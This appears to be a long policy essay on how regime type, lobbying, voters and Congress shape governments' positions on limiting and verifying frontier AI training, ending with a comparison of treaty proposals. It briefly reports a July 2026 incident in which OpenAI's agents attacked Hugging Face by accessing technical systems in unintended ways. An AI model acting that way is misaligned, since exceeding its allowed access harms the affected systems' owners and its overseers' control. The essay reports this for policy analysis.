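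Leaders keep their supporters with two kinds of goods. Public goods, such as clean water or national defence, benefit everyone. Private goods, such as money or government contracts, go only to supporters. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2020), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, argue that the larger W is, the more a leader relies on effective public policy. The reason lies in the leader's budget, which Zeilberger (2024), in *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, writes in this form:

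revenue ≥ (price of public goods × amount) + (W × private goods per supporter)

An extra supporter makes private rewards more expensive but adds nothing to the cost of a public good.

Suppose a leader has 1,000 units to spend, and can either divide them among W supporters or buy a public good worth 1 unit to each person in the country. If W is 10, each supporter would receive 100 units and so prefers the payment. If W is 100,000, each would receive 0.01 units and so prefers the public good. Supporters prefer the payment when W is below 1,000 and the public good when W is above it. In a country of a million people, the public good is worth a million units in total, but a leader with 10 supporters still does better by handing out the money.

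### Why supporters stay loyal

A challenger can offer the leader's supporters more money now but cannot credibly promise them a place in the next winning coalition. Zeilberger puts each supporter's chance of a place at W ÷ S. A supporter who changes sides therefore risks losing all future private goods, and this risk is greatest when W is small and S is large.

Take the leader with 1,000 units and 10 supporters again, and leave out public goods. The challenger offers the supporters all 1,000 units in the first period. After that, the challenger would pay each member of the new winning coalition as much as the present leader pays now. If people value each period at δ times the one before, the least the leader can pay each supporter is:

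payment = (1,000 ÷ W) × (1 − δ) ÷ (1 − δ × W ÷ S)

The table uses δ = 0.9.

| Size of the selectorate | Chance of a place under the challenger | Payment per supporter | What the leader keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 900 |
| 20 | 50% | 18 | 818 |
| 10 | 100% | 100 | 0 |

Zeilberger points out that this assumes supporters are safe under the present leader. If they fear a purge as much as a change of leader, the leader has to match the challenger's whole offer. Zeilberger contrasts Hu Jintao, who left the Chinese Communist Party largely intact, with Xi Jinping, whose anti-corruption campaign has jailed many senior officials. Xi may therefore have less freedom than the formula suggests, unless the campaign has also removed anyone who could challenge him. The political scientist Jessica Weeks also objects that senior figures in an autocracy often have power of their own and need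 not fall with the leader.

### What the theory predicts about AI

A limit on frontier training would affect at least four things that matter to a leader's supporters.

| Effect of a limit | Kind of good | Leaders it should influence most | Likely position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less risk of catastrophe | Public | Those with a large W | For the limit |
| Less economic or military advantage | Public | Those with a large W | Against |
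| Lower profits for AI companies | Private, if a few supporters own them | Those with a small W | Against |
| Fewer new tools for surveillance and control | Private | Those with a small W | Against |

The first two rows conflict. Let s be what the extra safety is worth to each person, a what each person loses in national advantage, and P the total private goods that the leader would lose. The leader's supporters gain from the limit if:

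s − a > P ÷ W

Suppose P is 1,000. If safety is worth 3 and advantage is worth 1, a leader favours the limit once W exceeds 500. If those values are swapped, no leader favours it, however large W is. The theory does not determine whether safety or advantage is worth more, so two presidents with equally large winning coalitions can disagree about limits if one of them thinks, as Trump does, that the danger is a hoax.

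W also drops out of the formula when P is zero. Bahrain and Kazakhstan have no frontier developer whose profits a limit would cut, so under the theory their leaders have no more reason to resist one than Norway's. For such countries, the theory makes the same prediction as the race hypothesis.

The clearest prediction is that a small coalition makes a leader more resistant to AI rules where supporters profit from AI or need it to stay in control, but even this depends on the rule. For example, a limit on new frontier training runs would not take away the facial recognition and censorship software that governments already have.

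Protection from catastrophe also benefits people in other countries, whose support a leader doesn't need. A leader with a very large coalition might still prefer that other countries accept limits while companies at home carry on.

Inspections might even be easier to negotiate with a small-coalition leader. In research on foreign aid, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that such leaders were more likely to trade policy concessions for money, because they had few supporters to compensate. The United States could perhaps trade a Gulf monarchy chips for inspection rights, while a democratic government would have to persuade its voters. The monarchy would still have to believe the inspectors were not there to weaken it.

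Capable AI could also change W, the size of the coalition a ruler needs to stay in power. A ruler who could replace soldiers and officials with machines would need fewer supporters. The people at risk of replacement would have a private reason to want limits on AI, and the ruler would have a strong reason to refuse them.

### Who signed, by type of government

Nobody can count a winning coalition directly. *A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) estimates its size using data from V-Dem, a University of Gothenburg project that asks thousands of experts to rate countries' political systems. *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival* (Kiflemariam and Knutsen, 2026) describes a more direct measure, which identifies the groups that would seriously endanger a regime if they withdrew their support. The data for that measure end in 2020, before most of the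 leaders who signed the September Call took office.

V-Dem's categories of government are cruder but run to 2025. Our World in Data's *Political regime* (2026) defines electoral autocracies as governments that hold multi-party elections without the freedoms that would make them free and fair. Closed autocracies do not let citizens choose both the chief executive and the legislature in multi-party elections. Kiflemariam and Knutsen say that democracies typically have larger support coalitions, so the categories are a rough guide to W.

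| V-Dem category | Countries that signed the Call at launch | Some that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 15, including Germany, Canada and Kenya | United States, Britain, France, Japan |
| Electoral autocracy | Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye | Russia, India |
| Closed autocracy | Bahrain, United Arab Emirates | China, Saudi Arabia |

V-Dem's 2025 report counted 88 democracies and 91 autocracies worldwide. By that count, about 17 percent of democracies and 5 percent of autocracies signed the Call. The difference fits the view that leaders with a large W favour limits, but much of it comes from one region. Norway and Finland launched the Call, and six of the 15 democratic signatories are Nordic or Baltic countries. Outside that region, 11 percent of democracies signed.

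The G20 is a better comparison because its members are more alike in size and influence. Four of its 13 democracies signed, as did one of its six autocracies, Türkiye. If five of the 19 countries had signed at random, there would have been a 48 percent chance of at most one being an autocracy. If one more autocracy had signed, autocracies would have had the higher signing rate. Some classifications are also uncertain. Democracy Without Borders reports that in 2025 V-Dem placed Mexico and Kenya only just on the democratic side, and Indonesia only just on the autocratic side.

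Countries with similar systems often made different choices. The UAE and Bahrain signed but Saudi Arabia did not, although all three are monarchies whose rulers probably depend on few people. Germany signed and France did not. Coalition size cannot explain either difference.

Coalition size also does a poor job of explaining why the US position changed. V-Dem no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy, the category with the strongest protection for rights and limits on the executive, but its *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) describes US elections as largely unaffected so far. Biden in 2020 and Trump in 2024 both needed tens of millions of votes, yet Biden's government signed the Bletchley declaration and Trump's refused to sign the Paris one.

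Political ideology could explain such a change better than coalition size. Vignoli and Onderco find that left-wing and right-wing leaders of democracies took significantly different lengths of time to ratify multilateral treaties. They find no such gap in other regimes, or after the Cold War. Their result shows that a leader's views can matter within a democracy, but it only weakly supports an ideological explanation of policy today.

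The signatures from autocracies refute a simple version of the theory, in which only leaders with large coalitions endorse oversight. But signing committed those leaders to little, so it doesn't show that they would accept oversight in practice. The UAE is the closest to a useful case, because its state owns AI developers that a strict regime might one day restrict.

Some of the smaller signatories may have wanted influence. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that "swing states" can gain power between the United States and China by running institutions that certify and audit AI systems. On this view, Singapore and the UAE would like to do some of the verifying themselves, which gives them a reason to support verification that is unrelated to the size of their rulers' winning coalitions.

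### Do democracies support arms control more?

Arms control offers many more cases. Peace Research Center Prague's *New article on democracy and state support for arms control* describes a study by Tobias Risse, who estimated governments' preferences from UN General Assembly votes between 1994 and 2016. He coded 1,178 resolutions by hand and recorded which countries sponsored them.

More democratic states were more supportive of conventional arms control, but there was no overall link between democracy and support for nuclear arms control. Democracies were more favourable to nuclear measures sponsored by other democracies and less favourable to those sponsored by non-democracies. If frontier AI resembles nuclear weapons in this respect, democracies should have favoured a Call launched by Norway and Finland, which makes the absence of Britain, France and Japan from it harder to explain by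 regime type.

Votes and ratifications give similar results for less sensitive weapons. *State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons* analyses how long governments took to ratify three treaties. It argues that democracies were more likely to ratify them, but that an insecure neighbourhood prevented or delayed ratification. Brender (2018), in *Determinants of International Arms Control Ratification*, studied 186 countries from 1975 to 2010. The results support the prediction that democracies ratify more arms-control treaties, and suggest that governments ratify more often when they give up little by complying.

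What a government gives up by signing matters in recent cases too. Finland, Estonia and Latvia left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines around the turn of 2026 because they feared Russia and wanted the option of using mines. All three signed the Call a few months later. They were democracies throughout, but giving up mines had become a security risk in a way that supporting AI oversight had not.

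The United States is an exception among democracies in arms control. According to the Forum on the Arms Trade (2022), 89 percent of the governments invited to Washington's Summit for Democracy belonged to the mine-ban treaty, 75 percent to the Arms Trade Treaty and 63 percent to the ban on cluster munitions. The United States belonged to none of the three. The 89 percent figure is weaker evidence about democracy than it seems, because about five in six of all states belonged to the mine-ban treaty at the time.

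Rivalry may affect support for arms control more than regime type does. *Interstate rivalry, major power status, and state support for arms control* (2025) also uses UN votes and the 1,178 coded resolutions. It finds that states that are not major powers support arms control less when one of their rivals is a major power. Such a rivalry makes little difference to major powers' support. This could help explain India's caution, given its rivalry with China, but Estonia and Latvia signed despite having reason to fear Russia.

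Very different governments also took the same side on military AI. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the United States and Russia both opposed two UN resolutions calling for more scrutiny of the risks of military AI. Most other states voted in favour.

### Democracies and monitored treaties

A government can support a treaty in general without consenting to monitoring. Böhmelt and Butkutė (2017), in *The Self-Selection of Democracies into Treaty Design*, studied this difference in 213 global environmental treaties. They called a treaty "hard law" if it had at least three of four features: monitoring, enforcement, precise targets and a procedure for settling disputes. Of the 213 treaties, 104 met this definition, but only 66 provided for monitoring.

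Treaties with a larger share of democracies among their members were less likely to be hard law. After controlling for a treaty's age, subject and number of members, Böhmelt and Butkutė estimated an effect of −1.74 on the log-odds scale (standard error 0.61). The odds that a treaty with only democratic members is hard law are therefore about a sixth of those for a similar treaty with no democracies. If the treaty with no democracies had a 70 percent chance of being hard law, the all-democratic treaty would have about a 29 percent chance.

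Böhmelt and Butkutė explain this with selectorate theory. Leaders with a large W are easier to remove, and voters may punish them for breaking an international promise, so they avoid treaties that could prove hard to obey. Applied to AI, this predicts that democratic leaders will readily sign general declarations but hesitate over strict, monitored limits, even though the theory had seemed to suggest that large-coalition leaders would naturally support safety.

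Governments have behaved this way so far. Fifteen democracies signed the Call, and none of them has agreed to international inspections of its training runs. But no autocracy has agreed to them either. The environmental evidence is indirect, because a treaty can count as hard law without any monitoring, and the study measured membership in 2006, often decades after governments wrote the treaty. Environmental monitors are also much less likely than AI inspectors to see military secrets.

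Research on inspections has focused on the form of agreements. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms-control agreements. In two-party agreements, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms. In agreements with more parties, they did so in only 53 percent of mechanisms, and treaty organisations or other outside bodies handled the rest. The paper concludes that the number of parties best predicts who inspects, but it does not compare democracies with autocracies.

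Even a strong link between democracy and inspections would not prove that W was the cause, because democracies also have freer newspapers, stronger courts and more independent companies. *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2008), written by the theory's own developers, accepts a criticism of how some of their original tests separated W from those other features. It reports new tests and still maintains that W predicts which goods a government provides.

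No published study seems to have tested selectorate theory on AI verification. A test would need governments with winning coalitions of different sizes to respond to the same inspection proposal, and nobody has yet put such a proposal to them.

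## How do companies, voters and legislatures shift a position?

In September 2026 Donald Trump called efforts to limit AI a "SICK conspiracy". Eight weeks later he told an interviewer that he did not mind guardrails. Over those weeks the United States still led China, had the same secrets to protect and had the same president answering to the same kind of electorate. These conditions change too slowly to explain the shift, so pressure from companies, voters and Congress is a more likely cause.

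### What the companies asked for

AI companies lobbied for some federal rules and against others. By June 2026 OpenAI had published a blueprint for a national framework that included evaluations for severe risks and third-party audits. A commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that the most important requirements depend on earlier steps that the blueprint does not mention. In early August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met White House officials to clear up confusion about frontier model regulation. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy that the rules stayed private.

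Employees went further than their companies had. On 28 July, two weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, leading figures from all the major developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Amodo, they asked the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building AI. They wanted the means to slow down later, which is a smaller request than a slowdown. Amodo sells such tools, so it has an interest in the letter's success.

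In his 12 September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also called for more government oversight. Share prices slipped the following Monday, partly because a slower build-out would reduce demand for chips, according to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026).

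Amodei's motives are open to question, because a leading AI company would benefit if everyone slowed down together. But Altman and Musk run competing companies and would have had little reason to agree if the proposal had simply protected Anthropic.

### What changed in Washington, and what Trump only said

Trump rejected the idea on 14 September, writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres. Fifteen days later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

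The companies promised four layers of control, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out:

- technical controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

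The accord is not a law, and it does not establish a common auditor or testing method. Each company designs its own controls and the auditor checks whether they work as intended, so a weak set could pass. The accord's text includes the statement that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law later, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

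The year's incidents influenced the accord. The companies promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", something OpenAI's agents had done in July.

Days after his party lost both houses of Congress, Trump told CBS's *60 Minutes* that he was open to working with Democrats on AI safeguards. He did not want rules that would put the country in "a deep second position" behind China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) notes that it is unclear how much he would accept.

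| Date in 2026 | Step | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| June | Trump issues his own full executive order on AI, more than 16 months after revoking Biden's | Policy |
| 28 July | Employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" | Speech |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay | Speech |
| 14 September | Trump rejects guardrails | Speech |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign the accord | Voluntary promises |
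| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress | Control of Congress from January |
| 9 November | Reuters reports that Trump doesn't "mind guardrails" | Speech |
| 16 November | The Commerce Department restricts remote access to AI chips | Binding policy on exports |
| 19–20 November | Trump opposes "globalist regulation", then announces "joint guardrails" with Xi | Speech |

Trump's language on domestic safeguards softened, but none of these steps set a legal limit on training in the United States or gave foreigners a right to check it. He also departed from the softer tone in November, when he wrote that he was "100% in favor" of super intelligence, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*.

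### Chip sellers against security officials

Companies have had a clearer effect on chip policy. In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with earlier controls. In July, soon after Jensen Huang met Trump, Nvidia announced that the government would allow the sales. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue.

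Security officials prevailed next. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other senior officials had persuaded Trump not to offer Xi a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. A month later Trump allowed sales of the H200, which is better than the H20 but older than Blackwell, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The remote-access rule of November 2026, which Nvidia opposed, was another win for security officials. Both groups had influence throughout, and policy followed whichever had most recently convinced the president.

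Nvidia's views also matter for verification, because some proposed methods would rely on security features in its chips. In August 2025 it published a statement against building kill switches and back doors into chips, days after China's internet regulator summoned it over suspected security risks in the H20. In December it introduced software that lets customers confirm where their chips are, but made it optional. A company that wants to sell chips in both the United States and China has good reason to avoid any feature that either government might suspect could be used for spying.

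### What the campaign money bought

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI in the midterms. Leading the Future, which the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman helped fund, wants light federal regulation. Public First, which has received money from Anthropic, wants stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that 41 of its 48 candidates won, while Public First spent more than $63 million and 10 of its 17 won.

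These success rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. The Intercept found that only 5 percent of direct spending by AI super PACs went to contested general elections, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reports that the side backed by the two industries lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election. This count combines both industries, but the cryptocurrency group Fairshake alone spent $166 million, so the result was probably more a defeat for crypto than for AI.

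Money did not reliably help the other side either. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost the Democratic primary for a House seat in the state even though Public First spent $15 million to support him, more than the $8 million Leading the Future spent against him.

The money may have mattered more as a threat. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, thinks Leading the Future wanted to scare lawmakers away from AI safety altogether, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. That threat looks weaker after November, and Brockman had already backed out in September of giving another $25 million.

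The networks mainly disagreed about whether one federal law should override state laws on AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. That dispute is about who regulates American companies at home, so a lawmaker could take either side and still oppose foreign inspectors.

### Do voters care enough?

Americans have repeatedly told pollsters that they want stricter AI rules. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025. They asked whether the government should keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose keeping the rules, and 9 percent chose faster development.

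That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, polled 2,000 adults. Sixty-four percent said developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) cites an October 2026 survey in which 66 percent of registered voters wanted more regulation of AI. In the NBC exit poll on 3 November, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

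Support for international limits is harder to judge from these polls. In the Gallup survey, more people wanted the United States to develop AI with a broad group of allies than on its own, but most also thought it important for the country to have more advanced AI than others. Neither result measures support for a treaty with China or for Chinese inspectors in US data centres.

Voters seem to rank the issue fairly high. In the exit poll, 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, including 65 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans. But the question combined AI with data centres, which people may oppose because of noise or electricity bills, and a voter can call any number of issues major. The Straits Times' *US midterms* also points to the cost of living, the war in Iran and the usual losses of a president's party.

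Local votes are better evidence because they put the issue to voters on its own. Voters in at least 38 jurisdictions approved bans or restrictions on data centres, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). These results are enough to worry a politician, but developers can build elsewhere, and a ban in one county does not show that its voters want an international agreement.

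### What the new Congress can do

From 3 January 2027 Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 in the House. They will run the committees, so they can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Trump's consent. The leading Democrats on House committees have already asked, but not yet required, five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them.

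Passing a law is much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, a tactic for blocking a vote, so Democrats need four Republicans to join them. On 1 December, just after Democrats chose him as majority leader, Chuck Schumer told reporters that the party would discuss changing or abolishing the filibuster, according to Jewish Insider's *Schumer handily defeats Van Hollen in Senate majority leader race* (2026).

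Trump could still veto the result. Overriding him takes two-thirds of those voting in each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats would need the votes of 11 Republican senators and, with 259 House seats, 31 Republican representatives.

Democrats also disagree about what to pass. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer predicts that Congress will pass a bill on frontier models in early 2027 and that Trump might sign it. The National Law Review is more cautious and considers bipartisan measures, such as chip controls and online safety for children, most likely to pass.

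Before the election Trump threatened to "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). WPXI's *The Latest* reports that by 1 December he was saying both sides wanted to make deals. So a law on audits and incident reports seems possible, especially since six companies have already promised audits. A pause seems very unlikely while he is president.

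### Sixty-seven votes for a treaty

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty. If all 100 vote and every Democrat is in favour, a treaty on training runs would also need 11 Republican votes. Past arms-control votes show that this is possible but difficult. The Senate approved the New START treaty with Russia by 71 votes to 26 in 2010, with 13 Republicans in favour. In 1999 it rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which got only 48 votes.

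The Senate cannot vote on a treaty until the president submits it, so the new majority cannot force one on Trump. He would have two other ways to make an agreement:

- Congress can approve it by an ordinary law, as it did in 1972 with the SALT I agreement on offensive missiles. This needs a majority in both houses and, in practice, usually 60 senators.
- The president can make it alone. The next president can then abandon it just as easily, as Trump did in 2018 with the Iran nuclear deal that Barack Obama had never submitted as a treaty.

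A 1961 law restricts the second option. It forbids the executive to commit the country to militarily significant limits on its armed forces or armaments except by treaty or legislation. Nobody has tested whether a cluster of AI chips counts as an armament.

Even a treaty might not get inspectors into data centres, because private companies own them. The US Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, but Congress had to pass a law in 1998 to govern inspections of American companies. Under that law, inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses entry, and the president can refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. If Congress copied that exemption for AI, the president could keep inspectors out of the data centres that a rival country most wanted to see.

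### Who shapes China's position?

Many organisations influence China's AI policy, although the country has no competitive national elections or independent legislature to shift its leaders' positions. Xi Jinping and the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, set the direction. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi called for self-reliance in AI and warned of its risks.

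Below them, the Cyberspace Administration of China assesses public chatbots before release and polices political content. The National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry promote the use of AI and domestic chips. The foreign ministry promotes China's proposals for global governance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the People's Liberation Army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an enemy does.

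Companies and scientists have less formal power. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments that an industry alliance drafted. Zhipu, now Z.ai, had already signed similar international commitments in Seoul. Prominent scientists such as Andrew Yao have called for research on verification, and in 2025 several Chinese institutions formed a national counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

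There is some evidence that Chinese companies disagree with their government, most clearly over chips. Large companies prefer Nvidia's chips to the domestic ones the government favours. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had overruled them, telling companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips.

China's cabinet, the State Council, planned a general AI law in 2023, and legal scholars published competing drafts the next year. The national legislature then left the law out of its plan for 2025. This suggests that officials who feared burdening the industry had prevailed, though they did not argue about it in public.

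The army's wish for speed is also in tension with Xi's insistence on human control, but this does not prove that generals have objected. None of this evidence shows which Chinese officials would favour or oppose foreign inspectors. It is safer to assume that Xi would decide, after hearing arguments that outsiders have no access to.

### How Mistral changed France's position

France is the best-documented case of domestic politics changing a middle power's position. In November 2023, near the end of negotiations on the EU AI Act, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for foundation models and proposed that companies follow codes of conduct instead. Mistral had lobbied hard against the rules. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was one of the company's advisers and shareholders.

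The EU adopted binding rules anyway, though lighter ones than some members of the European Parliament wanted. A few weeks after governments approved the text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. This annoyed legislators who had heard that Europe needed lighter rules to keep its companies independent of the Americans.

By November 2026 Macron was sponsoring a call for outside evaluation of frontier models, and Mistral signed it. Mistral and the French government had again moved together, but it is unclear which persuaded the other. Australia may be another example. It signed the September Call in the same year that its health data portal was breached, but the timing does not show that the breach led it to sign.

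### Does agreement have to wait for a crisis?

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Anton Leicht argues that governments will almost never agree on AI rules in advance because the United States needs little from other countries on AI, both great powers have too much to hide, and middle powers lack leverage. He adds that governments disagree about how important AI is, and that even if they agreed today, their priorities would change before they could finish a treaty. He cites the EU AI Act, which began as technical market regulation and nearly failed once heads of government took an interest.

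Leicht therefore expects leaders to negotiate narrow agreements in a hurry, after something has gone wrong. He recommends preparing short proposals that they could adopt in parts. His model is the 2015 Iran deal, which dealt with one danger from one country.

Much of 2026 went as Leicht would have predicted. After the attack on Hugging Face, the United States and China agreed on a narrow channel for incidents that did not cover training. Leicht also wrote that if Americans ever wanted to change how companies develop AI, they would do it through state and federal institutions. The midterms have so far produced plans for domestic laws and audits, but no comparable push for a treaty.

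He was less accurate about middle powers, which he thought cared less about AI than the great powers did and would avoid anything that might lose them American goodwill. Twenty countries asked for an international institution while the US government was resisting new ones. But they had not been able to make the United States or China join, so his point about leverage still holds.

The argument is also difficult to disprove. Leicht can explain any failure to agree by saying the crisis was too small, and he can call whatever preceded an agreement a crisis. If governments agreed to a monitored limit on training without a major disaster, that would be good evidence against him. His own examples fit the word "crisis" only loosely. Iran did not yet have a nuclear weapon in 2015, and the naval powers of 1922 acted mainly because the arms race had become too expensive. In both cases, carrying on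 had become politically damaging, and an election can also make it so.

Waiting is also risky, because if the tools requested in the July letter do not exist when a crisis comes, governments may agree to a limit that nobody can verify.

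## What verification agreement could governments accept?

If a crisis made governments want an agreement, they would probably start from existing proposals. Three of these differ enough to show the main choices.

The strictest proposal, from the nonprofit MIRI, is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains the full text of a treaty, led by the United States and China, to limit training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency that would certify countries' regulation of frontier AI, and a pact to sell advanced chips only to certified countries. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) proposes a worldwide monitoring network that would send inspectors when it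 detected something unusual. The paper draws on a database of arms-control agreements at the Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala, Sweden.

| | US–China limit | Certification | Monitoring network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States and China, then as many states as possible | American allies, probably without China | Many states |
| Limit | No training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | No fixed cap; national regulators assess runs above about 10²⁶ FLOP | Left to the treaty |
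| Inspector | American and Chinese inspectors and a joint technical body | National regulators, which the agency checks | International staff |
| Reward for joining | Chips, and continued use of existing models | Advanced chips and a share of AI's benefits | Not specified |
| Response to violation | Sanctions, loss of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes | No advanced chips until the state complies | An inspection; no penalty specified |

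### What would each limit forbid?

A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is about 1/500 of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. It would have ruled out Kimi K2 Thinking and, narrowly, India's EKA-1. Under the US–China draft, a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could start only after on-site American and Chinese inspectors had approved it in writing. The draft also bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP, because developers could otherwise keep improving the powerful models they already have.

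Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and that amount keeps falling as algorithms improve. So they would also restrict research on better training methods, on training spread across many sites, and on faster AI chips.

To enforce the research ban, governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. This is conceivable because, by the draft's estimate, the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But people can develop new ideas without a data centre, and it would be hard to define which research is forbidden. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check compliance with such a ban, but deliberately leaves open which research it would cover. The ban is probably the part of the draft that governments would find hardest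 to accept.

The draft also requires each state to register every cluster larger than 16 H100s within 120 days and to update the list every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to perform 10²⁴. The new US export rule lets a foreign data centre rent about 47 times that much computing power to Chinese companies before its supplier needs a licence.

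Under Belfield's proposal, a company planning a training run larger than 10²⁶ FLOP would notify its national regulator and submit a risk assessment, and such runs might eventually need regulatory approval. The threshold would rise over time so that only a few developers had to comply. A state could therefore keep building more capable models under this certification system, but not under the US–China limit.

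Andersson Sundén and colleagues take a treaty as given and ask how to verify compliance with it. Their network comes without a proposed limit, so governments could combine it with either of the other designs.

### How many states must join?

An agreement between the United States and China could cover most frontier developers, but it might not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both paused, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years.

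A lower cap on training compute requires more states to join. At 40 percent utilisation, 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days but would need eight years to reach 10²⁶. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP therefore fails if any country with a modest data centre stays out and ignores it. Koopmanschap and Barten call the point at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". Better algorithms bring that point closer.

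Belfield argues that controlling the supply of chips takes only five governments: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in making AI chips each depend on one to three companies, while each product on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between six and 59 manufacturers. The five governments could slow the growth of hidden compute, but they could not recall chips that other countries already have or stop China from making its own.

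Taiwan is a special problem because Beijing would not accept it as a party to a treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the solution already used for nuclear power. Taiwan does not belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) but admits inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

States outside an agreement may also reject rules they had no part in writing. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) makes this objection to a proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that democracies coordinate their rules and share chips with one another. Ryan argues that inspectors need access wherever the danger is, including in unfriendly countries. He wants a process open to all UN members, with a central role for the states most exposed to AI-assisted attacks.

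But the broader a negotiation is, the more one powerful state can obstruct. Ryan himself recalls that in 2001 the United States rejected a plan, developed over a decade, to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996 still cannot take effect, because some of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. Its organisation has nevertheless built most of the 337 facilities planned for its monitoring system. An AI agreement could likewise go ahead before every state agrees, starting with a few, provided that others could join later on equal terms.

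### Who inspects whom?

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows the value of reciprocal inspection. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside an American plant in Utah. The Soviet Union had to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States, but each side could inspect the other on the same terms. The inspections ended after 13 years, as planned. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking it.

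The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states and requires all other members to accept inspections. About 190 states joined despite these unequal duties, but India refused, calling the treaty discriminatory, and built nuclear weapons. Unequal duties can therefore keep an important state out of an agreement even when most states accept them.

The US–China draft has a similar inequality. A Kenyan university that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need the approval of American and Chinese inspectors, while Kenya would have no say over a training run in Texas. Belfield admits that conditional chip sales could also look like an unfair division between states that are allowed to have a technology and states that are not.

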